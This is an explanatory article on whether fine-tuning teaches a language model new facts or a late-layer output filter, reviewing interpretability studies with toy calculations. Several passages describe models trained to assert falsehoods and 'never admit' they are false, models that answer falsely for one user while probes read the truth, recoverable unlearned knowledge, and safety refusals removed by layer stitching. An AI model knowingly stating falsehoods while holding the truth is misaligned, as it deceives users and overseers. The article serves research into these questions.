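# Does Fine-Tuning Teach a Language Model Facts or a General Output Filter?

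## What would it mean to learn a filter rather than a fact?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of text, from which it learns grammar, style and many facts. They or others often then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, for example to make it follow instructions or stop giving an outdated name for the prime minister. The base model is the model before this fine-tuning, even if someone had already trained it to chat.

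It is easy to observe that fine-tuning changes a model's answers, but much harder to establish what the model has learned. It may have learned the content of the new examples, or it may have learned a general way of answering that the examples happened to display and that now shapes its replies to unrelated questions. In one version of the second idea, the last layers of the network come to act as a filter on the output, while the knowledge stored elsewhere stays the same. The difference matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model to correct a fact or remove dangerous information. If the model has learned only a filter, the correction may spill over into other answers, and the dangerous information may still be recoverable.

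### The Sydney example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on a few hundred questions and answers that all say, in varying words, that Australia's capital is Sydney. The capital is actually Canberra, but the model now answers "Sydney" to the question it was trained on. It could have learned any of several different things that would produce this answer, and we can only tell which by asking it other questions.

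| What the model learned | Where does Australia's parliament sit? | What is the capital of France? | What is 7 + 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed fact | Sydney | Paris | 12 |
| A habit of giving wrong capitals | Canberra | Lyon, or another wrong city | 12 |
| A habit of giving wrong answers | Melbourne, or another wrong city | Lyon, or another wrong city | 13, or another wrong number |

Changing a fact means changing what the model holds true about one subject. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) gives the usual formal definition. A fact is a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, here Australia, capital and Canberra. A successful edit makes the model complete the prompt (s, r) with a new object o′ and leaves unrelated knowledge and abilities unchanged. The parliament question also tests whether the model adopts the consequences of the new fact, which this definition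 does not require.

Both habits in the table are output filters, meaning learned changes that alter what the model says across many inputs but leave its stored knowledge in place. They differ in how widely they apply. One question isn't enough to identify either habit, since a model that has learned to give wrong answers could name Sydney as the seat of parliament by chance. The French question is the main way to tell a filter from a changed fact, and the sum then shows how far the filter extends.

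The model might also do worse than any outcome in the table, giving "Sydney" as a memorised reply to the trained question and answering everything else, including the parliament question, as before. Experiments suggest this is a real possibility. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", 1,000 for each country, and trained matched copies on the same texts with the true capitals. On direct probes, the falsely trained models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. The models were then asked yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule turned seven such answers into a choice from eight cities. The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of rounds, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often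 than with the truthful copies. Part of the gap between the direct probes and these rounds comes from the rule, which corrects any single wrong answer. But even on a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model's answer favoured the false one in only 42.4 percent of rounds.

A smaller check in the same work resembles the parliament question. One model had learned that Chile's capital is Berlin. When the researchers asked only for the currency used in Chile's capital, it answered with the Chilean peso, but when they asked it to name the capital first, it gave Berlin and then the euro. Only four prompts, covering two countries, qualified for this comparison, so it shows that a model can give conflicting answers in this way, but not how often. Still, the result makes it hard to say flatly that the model has, or has not, learned the fact.

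### How a model produces an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token's position it keeps a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The model's layers, several dozen in most current models, take turns reading this vector and adding to it. The running vector is called the residual stream. After the final layer, an output matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

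Each layer adds two things. Attention moves information between positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones, so that at the end of "The capital of Australia is" the model can draw on both "capital" and "Australia". The other component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP (also called the feed-forward layer), works on each position separately. In the notation of Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, which leaves out some minor steps, layer ℓ computes

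X(ℓ+1) = X(ℓ) + M(ℓ) + A(ℓ)

where X is the residual stream, M the output of the MLP and A the output of attention.

The MLPs hold about two-thirds of a typical model's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of reading them that most later work on stored facts has adopted. An MLP has two weight matrices. The rows of one are keys, each of which responds to some pattern in the incoming vector x, and the strength of the responses gives a list of coefficients m. The rows of the other, V, are value vectors, each of which raises the scores of certain words. The output is the sum of the value vectors, weighted by the coefficients:

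M = mV = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

To test this reading, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key in layer 16, for example, responded to passages about television shows. In layers 1 to 10, the word a value ranked highest almost never matched the word that followed its key's top passage. From layer 11 upwards, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, which is far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance but still a small minority. A typical input also activates hundreds of these memory cells in every layer, so it is too simple to say that each cell stores one fact. The formula is exact apart from bias terms, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as one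 interpretation of the layer.

A tiny case shows why the formula matters here. Take an MLP with two memory cells and a vocabulary of two words, Canberra and Sydney, and let each value vector list its support for those words in that order: v₁ = (3, 0) and v₂ = (0, 2). For the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the base model's coefficients are m = (1, 0.5), which gives

M = 1 × (3, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 1)

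If nothing else contributes to the scores, Canberra gets a probability of 88 percent. Now let fine-tuning shift the coefficients to m = (0.2, 1.5):

M = 0.2 × (3, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 2) = (0.6, 3)

Canberra's probability falls to 8 percent and the model answers "Sydney", although no entry of V has changed. Restoring the old coefficients brings Canberra back. Suppose instead that fine-tuning leaves m at (1, 0.5) and rewrites v₁ as (0, 3). The output is then (0, 4), which also gives "Sydney". Restoring the old coefficients has no effect in this case, because they did not change and this layer no longer contains any support for Canberra.

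The coefficients depend on the input, so the arithmetic alone does not show that the first model has learned a filter and the second a changed fact. The first model's change is a filter if the coefficients shift on every question about a capital, but it is as narrow as any edited fact if they shift only on prompts about Australia's capital. The coefficients can shift either because this layer's keys have changed or because earlier layers now produce a different x.

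### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning shows the model an example, measures how probable the model makes each token of the desired answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. It repeats this over the whole dataset, often several times. The procedure doesn't specify which layers should change or how far the effect should reach. Any adjustment that makes "Sydney" likely on the training questions meets the training objective, so the Sydney examples alone don't determine what the model learns.

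Many of the relevant experiments use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The base model multiplies by a matrix W, and the fine-tuned model multiplies by W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-8 adapter trains only 65,536. Deleting the adapter restores the base model exactly, but this doesn't show that the fine-tuned model kept its old knowledge. With the adapter in place, the model computes with the sum, which can behave as if W had been overwritten.

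### Four tools for looking inside

Researchers who want to know what has changed inside a model rely mostly on four techniques.

- Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with that from another run or another model, to see what the output depends on. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, one saves an MLP's output on "The Louvre is in", inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether "Paris" gains on "Rome".
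- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which does not yet mean that the model uses it.
- The logit lens decodes an intermediate activation through the model's output matrix to see which words it favours at that depth. In the Sydney case it might show Canberra leading in the middle layers and Sydney overtaking it near the end.
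- A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards a concept or behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) built such vectors by subtracting a base model's activations on unrelated web text from those of its fine-tuned version, and adding them produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data.

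Patching can give misleading evidence about late layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two. In a run on random words, restoring the later neuron's output brings back "Prize" even though the early head is still processing the wrong input, because the saved output already includes the head's contribution. Similarly, restoring a late layer's coefficients from the base model also restores the effects of the base model's earlier layers on them.

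Stitching is the large-scale form of patching. It feeds one model's whole residual stream at some layer to the remaining layers of another.

### Scope, site and stored knowledge

People arguing about filters and facts tend to conflate three questions. The first is which inputs get a different answer after fine-tuning. The second is which layers cause the difference. The third is what happened to the knowledge the model already had.

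Measuring scope requires a fair comparison, because further training of any kind can disturb a model. Tian and Rizoiu trained a nine-billion-parameter model on texts that gave Spain's capital as Beijing. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell 4.39 percentage points below the base model's. But it scored only 0.31 points lower than a matched copy whose training texts said "Madrid" throughout, a difference within the margin of error, so the drop is not good evidence of a general habit of wrong answers. A model trained to answer "Sydney" should likewise be compared with one that went through the same training with "Canberra" in the answers.

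Reversing a behaviour is not enough to show where in the model fine-tuning caused it. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, stitched base models' activations into fine-tuned ones, layer by layer, to find where the old behaviour returned. They point out that a reversal at a given layer has two possible explanations. Either the change lies at or below that layer, or the later layers did change but cannot overcome the base activations they receive. Locating the change therefore also requires showing that the fine-tuned activations up to that layer install the behaviour in the base model. Some behaviours took many more layers to install than to remove.

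Fine-tuning can leave a stored fact in one of three states. The model may have kept it, so that some ordinary question still brings out Canberra. It may be unreachable, meaning that the weights still encode it but only an intervention inside the network, or further training, will retrieve it. Or fine-tuning may have overwritten it. Models can give the same answer even when the fact is in different states. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on false versions of 12 facts, one fact at a time and in two ways. They generated one set of training answers by telling a model to assert the claim and never admit that it was false, and the other by describing a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training. Models trained either way stated the false fact on new questions. However, a truthfulness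 probe mostly scored the false statement above the true one after the described-world training, and showed more surviving belief in the truth after training on the answers from the model told to assert the claim.

Whether a model "still knows" something also depends on the measure, so anyone who claims it does should specify which one they used. When the same group trained the model on wrong answers across whole subjects, such as mathematics and cooking, its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth. But the more wrong the trained answers were, the less well the probe could distinguish them from true ones.

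In published cases, the answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. Hong and colleagues studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove specified knowledge, in two seven-billion-parameter models. When they restored the base model's MLP coefficients in the last two or three layers, the models recovered most of their original output on the removed topics. Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect. The unlearning had also changed answers to unrelated questions.

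*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a fairly broad change from assistant training. After their developers trained them into assistants, six models became worse on average at judging whether German texts came from a human or an AI, although probes could still separate the two kinds of text. In the two models with saved versions from each stage of that training, Laubrock used stitching to trace the change to weights in the early layers. The comparison with Sydney is loose, since assistant training is broad and the relevant information was in the prompt rather than in memory.

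A model's late layers can hold specific facts. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) taught models invented facts about which actors had appeared together, then moved selected fine-tuned weights into models without those facts. In Gemma and Llama 3, moving the attention output matrices and MLPs from the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the new knowledge, provided the receiving model had already trained on sentences of the same form. The researchers found one other route, through the processing of the first actor's name.

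A fact can also be stored in an early layer. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) describes a fact that researchers wrote into layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Later fine-tuning damaged the fact most when it changed the layers around the tenth. When it changed only the layers after the fortieth, the model retained the fact as well as knowledge from its original training. The researchers chose the layer, so the result does not show where ordinary fine-tuning would store a fact.

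| Case | Scope | Site | Earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned topics (Hong and colleagues) | Broad | Late | Kept in the value vectors |
| Human-or-AI judgments (Laubrock) | Broad within one kind of task | Early | Information still decodable |
| Invented film facts (Nief and colleagues) | Specific facts | Partly late | Not tested |
| One edited fact (*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning*) | Single fact | Early | Not tested for the replaced fact |

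### The strong form of the filter view

In the strong form of the filter view, fine-tuning makes a broad change in the late layers (roughly the last fifth of the network) and leaves the old knowledge intact. Hong and colleagues' account of unlearning comes closest to stating this view in full. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which is related and better known, is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in its original training and that later training mostly teaches it a format and style of response. It shares the filter view's claim about knowledge but not necessarily its claim about layers. Laubrock's results on how the model represents text largely support this hypothesis, but the change he traced began far from the output.

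The strong view needs all of its parts to be true, and each could be false on its own. If the change is broad, the Sydney model should also get France's capital wrong, and perhaps the sum, more often than the Canberra model does. If it gets both right as often as the Canberra model, that would count against a filter, even if the late layers alone caused the change in its behavior.

If the claim about late layers is right, stitching the first 25 layers of a 32-layer base model to the fine-tuned model's last seven should still produce "Sydney", and the reverse arrangement should produce "Canberra". Results from similar experiments differ between models. Sharma and Trivedi measured how often safety-trained models refused harmful requests after a stitch. In Mistral-7B, the refusal rate had fallen halfway to the base model's level when the stitch was at about 31 percent of the network's depth,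 and the remaining fine-tuned layers, more than two-thirds of the total, could not restore it. In a version of Tülu 3, the halfway point came at about 88 percent.

If the knowledge is intact, the model should still place Australia's parliament in Canberra, a probe should still classify "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, and restoring the old coefficients should bring back the right answer. Restoring only the coefficients is more informative than copying the base model's whole residual stream at a late layer. The copied stream may already contain the answer "Canberra", so getting that answer back would show little about the fine-tuned weights. When only the coefficients are restored, the value vectors that turn them into words still belong to the fine-tuned model.

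The changed-fact view predicts that the model will place Australia's parliament in Sydney, name Paris as the capital of France and answer 12 to the sum. It makes no claim about layers, so it is compatible with evidence that a new answer arises late. The parliament question is its weak point, because a model could call Sydney the capital and still place parliament in Canberra. Such a model has not learned a new fact about Australia in any useful sense, and if it also names Paris correctly, it has not learned a filter either. Interpreting such mixed results requires both behavioural and internal tests on the same model.

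## Why does fine-tuning change the late layers most?

The idea that fine-tuning acts on the late layers comes largely from comparing a model's activations on the same texts before and after fine-tuning. The activations usually differ little in the early layers and most near the output. But this pattern would also appear if the early layers had caused the new behaviour, so it is weaker evidence about causes than it seems.

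### How common the pattern is

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, looked for the pattern in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with roughly 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models came from four families: transformer encoders such as BERT, which read a text in both directions; transformer decoders such as GPT-2, which predict the next word, as chatbots do; a state-space model, Mamba; and a recurrent network, RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

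For each run, Billa fed the same 290 inputs to the model before and after training and recorded its activations at seven depths. The main measure, Procrustes distance, rotates one set of activation vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It ranges from 0, when the two sets match after rotation, to √2 (about 1.41), when they are unrelated. A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which inputs a layer represents as similar before and after training, and equals 1 if that pattern is unchanged. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven values, where a positive slope means the change grows towards the output.

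The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs in the main set that used ordinary training. The exception, a run on the code model CodeGen, had a slope of −0.03. These runs covered five training recipes, including LoRA and one that froze the lower half of the network. The default recipe slightly favoured the late layers because each layer's learning rate was 95 percent of the rate of the layer above, so the lowest of 12 layers had about 57 percent of the top layer's rate. But the slope was also positive when every layer had the same rate, and in all 12 ordinary runs on the six larger models.

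A positive slope is a loose criterion, though. The final layer accounted for 98 percent of the total CKA change across the seven depths in GPT-2, but only 41 percent in BERT-base. In one run on Pythia-160m, a small decoder, the Procrustes distance was 0.13 near the input, 1.18 at 40 percent of the depth and 0.57 at the final layer. The slope is clearly positive because so little changed near the input, but the final layer changed only about half as much as the layer at 40 percent.

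### What happens when every layer's weights move equally

Late layers might change most because they receive larger updates. Fine-tuning calculates updates backwards from the loss, which measures how improbable the desired answer is under the model. The gradient, the signal used to update each layer, passes back through the later layers before reaching the early ones and can shrink on the way. Common optimisers such as AdamW, which Billa used, rescale the updates, which weakens this effect but does not guarantee equal changes.

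Billa's control, equal-step, removes the difference. After every training step it rescales each layer's update ΔW so that

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001

where ‖W‖ is the overall size of the layer's weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose two layers both have weights of size 50. If the optimiser proposes an update of size 0.2 for the late layer and 0.01 for the early one, equal-step divides the former by four and multiplies the latter by five, so that both have size 0.05. The direction of each update stays the same. If the late layers changed most only because of larger updates, the slope should now disappear.

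It disappeared in some models and survived in others. The table gives slopes for word prediction and for SimCSE, an objective that pulls together the vectors for two noisy versions of the same sentence and pushes apart the vectors for different sentences.

| Model | Block type | Word prediction, ordinary training | Word prediction, equal-step | SimCSE, equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.668 |
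| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | −0.146 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 | Not tested |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 | Not tested |

In a sequential block, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it, while in a parallel block both read the same stream. Small models with sequential blocks kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 combinations of model and objective. Small models with parallel blocks clearly kept one in only two of eight, both in CodeGen. The contrast did not hold at larger scale. The slope for word prediction in Pythia, which has parallel blocks, rose from zero at 160 million parameters to 0.265 at 1.4 billion, while the slope in OPT, which has sequential blocks, fell to a third of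 its value in the smaller model. One larger model of each type is too few to show how the trend continues.

The training objective also mattered. SimCSE lost its positive slope in all four decoders, which Billa attributes partly to the equal-step control. SimCSE produces almost no gradient in the early layers of these models, so equal-step magnifies updates that are mostly noise. In OPT-125m, the Procrustes distance exceeded 1.1 at six of the seven depths, on a scale that ends at 1.41. Training had scrambled nearly the whole network, so the slope is weak evidence of where the model would otherwise have changed.

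Update size therefore explains much of the pattern in some models and little of it in others. Billa takes a slope that survives Equal-step as a sign of real structure in how the model uses its depth. That may be right, but such a slope doesn't show that the late layers learned the new task. Equal-step equalises the changes to the weights, but the activations at the final layer still reflect the changes in every layer below. A slope could survive because the effects of those changes accumulate.

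### The same pattern in instruction-tuned models

Billa's runs did not include instruction tuning, the training on example requests and responses that helps turn a text predictor into an assistant. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the differences using CKA, cosine similarity, the distance between average activations, and changes in the attention weights. They also used entropy and effective rank to estimate how many independent directions a layer's activations occupy.

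In the 32-billion-parameter model, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94. The average activation moved by less than 1 in most layers, but by more than 12 at the end of the last five layers. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones. They therefore call the final layers sensitive. They call the layers between 20 and 80 percent of the way through the model stable, because the two versions stay close there and measures such as effective rank change little from one layer to the next.

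However, the effective rank pattern has little to do with fine-tuning. The original models show the same plateau and sharp drop in the last fifth of their layers, so the pattern reflects how these networks process text in general. The jump in the average activation is also hard to interpret, because activations become much larger in those layers. The average is still useful for testing the filter view, because CKA and Procrustes distance both subtract it before comparing and so would not detect a filter that added the same vector to every input.

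Zhao and colleagues then trained only some of the layers. They divided each network into five blocks and placed LoRA adapters in selected blocks, keeping the number of trained parameters nearly constant. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5 percent with adapters in a single middle block and 28 percent with standard LoRA in every layer. The abstract reports a gain of up to 10.2 percent, but these two scores differ by 9.5 percentage points. In both the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, the best middle arrangement beat standard LoRA by three points. Training only the top block did badly, with the smallest model scoring 13.5 percent, compared with 19 percent for standard LoRA.

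The best arrangement differed between models, so part of each gain may come from picking the best of several. Even so, the block that ordinary fine-tuning changes most was a poor place to train. Billa found something similar by unfreezing layers from the top down. With SimCSE, both BERT and Mamba came within 5 percent of full fine-tuning's loss only when the whole network was unfrozen, although their activations changed most near the output.

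These results show which layers can learn a task well, but full fine-tuning may store what it learns in different layers. Training only the middle layers may produce a different solution from training them all, just as researchers can write a new fact into almost any layer. Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the original and tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter model, but the MMLU scores they report changed by only 0.001 to 0.003, too little to show which layers hold what full fine-tuning learned.

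### How an early change becomes a late difference

The late layers' outputs can differ most after fine-tuning even if those layers' weights haven't changed. For example, a three-layer model might have a residual stream that holds two numbers, the support for Canberra and the support for Sydney, which both start at 1. In the base model, layer 1 adds 0.1 to Canberra's number. Layers 2 and 3 each add twice Canberra's lead to Canberra's number and subtract the same amount from Sydney's, which multiplies the lead by five. Fine-tuning changes only layer 1, which now adds the 0.1 to Sydney's number instead.

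| After | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (1.1, 1.0) | (1.0, 1.1) | 0.14 |
| Layer 2 | (1.3, 0.8) | (0.8, 1.3) | 0.71 |
| Layer 3 | (2.3, −0.2) | (−0.2, 2.3) | 3.54 |

If we use the final numbers as the scores, fine-tuning lowers Canberra's probability from 92 percent to 8 percent. Layers 2 and 3 have the same weights in both models, yet the distance between the models' activations is 25 times as large after layer 3 as after layer 1. Someone comparing activations layer by layer would therefore wrongly conclude that fine-tuning changed layer 3 most. Replacing the fine-tuned model's layer 1 with the base model's restores Canberra, while replacing layers 2 and 3 has no effect.

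A large late change can also have no effect on the model's answer probabilities. If fine-tuning had left layer 1 unchanged and made layer 3 add an extra 5 to both numbers, the final vector would be (7.3, 4.8), which is 7.07 away from the base model's, twice the distance in the table. Canberra's probability would still be 92 percent, because it depends only on the gap between the two scores.

Changes also carry forward from layer to layer in real models. In one of Billa's runs on BERT-base, the lower six of the 12 layers were frozen, yet the Procrustes distance was 0.058 near the bottom of those six and 0.090 near the top. A frozen layer's output can change only if its input does, so the difference must have started in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, and grown as it passed through the frozen layers. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reports a case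 closer to the toy model. Most of the trained parameters were in the lower layers, but the words that the logit lens decoded differed most from the base model's in the later layers.

We should also expect a difference in the late layers wherever the cause lies. If fine-tuning leaves the output matrix unchanged, the model's final vector must change for its output probabilities to change, but its early activations can stay the same. Any change in behaviour will then appear at the last layer, so finding it there doesn't show where it began.

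### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Several groups have compared how much parts of a model change with an estimate of how much those changes matter, and the two often don't match. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…*, trained 1,070 models from 12 base models. The weights changed more towards the top of the network, but the layers where the size of the change correlated most strongly with gains in accuracy were about 60 percent of the way up. This is only a correlation, and a middle layer could change more in successful runs without causing their success.

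In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) estimated importance more directly. They fine-tuned four models, the largest with seven billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The researchers then estimated how much the output would change if each connection between components carried activations from a corrupted input, such as a film review with the word "tedious" masked. Patching in these activations at the 400 connections with the largest estimated effects cut performance by 79 to 86 percent, compared with 44 to 67 percent for 400 random connections.

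The important connections clustered in a few layers, and these were often not the layers that had changed most. This is good evidence that a layer's importance can differ from how much it changed. It does not show which changes taught the model its task, because the base model may already have relied on the same connections.

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) replaced a few neighbouring layers at a time in fine-tuned models with the same layers from the base model, then measured how much the loss rose. The loss tended to rise most where activations already changed sharply from one layer to the next before fine-tuning. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, this was between layers 8 and 14.

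The answer also depends on what one measures. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared a mathematics model with a general assistant of the same design. Only 3.8 to 5.6 percent of the channels (single coordinates of a layer) in the top 1 percent by activation difference were also in the top 1 percent by weight difference. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, words related to the fine-tuning data were easiest to read from the last layer, but steering vectors worked best in the middle layer.

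A reproducible pattern of change across layers does not establish that the most changed layer causes the new behaviour. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model in which CKA showed the largest change at the third-to-last layer. The layer profile was almost identical with reworded prompts and across three separate training runs, with correlations of 0.99. The paper still calls the result correlational, because it identifies a candidate layer without showing that the layer is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

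The size of a change in weights or activations therefore does not show how much it affects behaviour. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found that the weights of a 64-layer coding model changed by nearly the same amount in every layer from 2 to 63, yet swapping layers between two trained versions traced the whole shift in behaviour to layers 16 to 47. Finding which layers cause a shift requires an intervention like this swap or the stitching that Sharma and Trivedi used.

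## Does a fine-tuned model still hold knowledge that it no longer states?

A model that says Australia's capital is Sydney after fine-tuning may have lost the fact that it is Canberra, or may only have stopped stating it. To find out which, researchers look for traces of the old knowledge in the model's activations and its other answers, or check how quickly further training brings the old answer back. They often find such traces. This is good evidence that fine-tuning has not overwritten the knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it has added a filter near the output.

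### The wrapper idea

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) examines whether fine-tuning deletes an ability or only hides it. Nobody knows exactly which abilities a model trained on web text had before fine-tuning, so the researchers worked mainly with small transformers whose abilities they controlled. They made some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar.

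In the main task, the base model can count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, and fine-tuning trains it to count *b* instead. In some runs, the researchers made every fine-tuning string contain exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could then get every training answer right by counting *a* and adding one. This shortcut correctly gives 3 for "abbab", but it gives 4 for "aaab", which has only one *b*. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the model now computes g(f(x)), which here is f(x) + 1.

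Models that had almost never counted *b* before fine-tuning generally learned the shortcut. Linear probes could read the number of *a*'s from these models' intermediate layers, as expected if the models had put a wrapper around the old ability and were still computing that number. The researchers then searched for the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. Removing 5 to 15 neurons let the models count *a* again and made them worse at the new task. This is stronger evidence than the probe results, because removing neurons is unlikely to create a counting procedure that was not already there.

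The results were clearest when the learning rate for fine-tuning was one-hundredth of the average rate in the original training. At one-tenth of the original rate, the probes recovered less of the old count in models that had rarely counted *b* before fine-tuning. The compiled models mostly kept attending to *a*, except when the learning rate was high and the data contained no shortcut. Whether fine-tuning hides an ability or replaces it therefore depends partly on how the developer trains the model. Counting is a procedure, and a stored fact might not survive fine-tuning in the same way.

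### How quickly the old ability returns

Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task, reasoning that an ability that returns quickly was never deleted. Because any model can eventually learn to count *a*, they used as a baseline a model that had learned to count *b* from the start. Training it to count *a* took about 4,500 steps and worked only at the higher learning rate. Fine-tuned models that had also counted *b* fairly often in their original training recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely seen *b* needed about 3,000. The researchers had found wrappers by probing and pruning in this last group, so the best evidence for wrappers comes from the fine-tuned models that recovered most slowly.

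They ran a more realistic version with models that write short children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop using plot twists. The fairest comparison is with a control that had never seen a twist in its original training, because both models began with twists in 12 percent of their stories. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned model used them in 56 percent of its stories and the control in 31 percent. After 300 steps, the figures were 69 and 44 percent, and after 3,000 the control was slightly ahead. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each sample was probably about 16 stories. If so, the gap after 30 steps is nine stories against five.

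The head start is probably real, since the other fine-tuned versions also relearned faster than the control. But the control also learned quickly, even though it had never been taught the material. If a model fine-tuned to answer "Sydney" relearns "Canberra" in 30 steps, that is weak evidence that it still held the fact, unless a comparable model that never knew Australia's capital takes much longer.

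### The truth behind a false answer

A model can also learn to give false answers only in certain circumstances. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, the training answers for Bob marked a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

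The researchers trained linear probes on the Alice prompts, where the model's answer matches the truth, so a probe could learn to track either one. They then applied the probes to the Bob prompts, where the two differ. In the middle layers, the probes mostly kept tracking the truth, even though the model went on to answer falsely.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The floor was the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling was that of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method closed 89 percent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probe only on easy questions from Alice and tested it on hard ones from Bob. The floor was then 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so it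 recovered

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

or about three-quarters of the gap.

In the later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's false answers instead. The final layer still contained information about the correct answers, though. When the researchers trained a new probe on the correct answers to Bob's prompts, it could read them from that layer with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The earlier probes had probably picked up the answer the model was about to give as well as the truth.

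However, Mallen and colleagues trained their models to answer Alice correctly, so the models had to retain the truth. Training a model only to answer "Sydney" does not require it to retain "Canberra". In the task most like the Sydney example, Bob was supposed to treat the largest city in a region as its capital. This task is the least informative, because the models barely learned the rule and the floor of 0.89 was close to the ceiling of 0.93. The single-fact experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are closer to the Sydney example, and their probe results depended on how the false training answers had been written.

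### What assistant training keeps

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied assistant training, which, like most fine-tuning, does not aim to make a model say false things. The study compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with two later versions of each, one trained only on example conversations and one that had completed all of its developer's training. The comparison covered factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence.

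To find where the models handle facts, they asked each model to judge a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", patched in one activation at a time from a true one, "The city of Paris is in France", and measured how far

log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

rose. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where the relevant information passes. In the Llama models, the maps before and after training had correlations of 0.979 to 0.998 across seven datasets. That is very close, but the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so a weak new site would not show up. The maps also trace activations, which do not necessarily reveal which weights store a fact.

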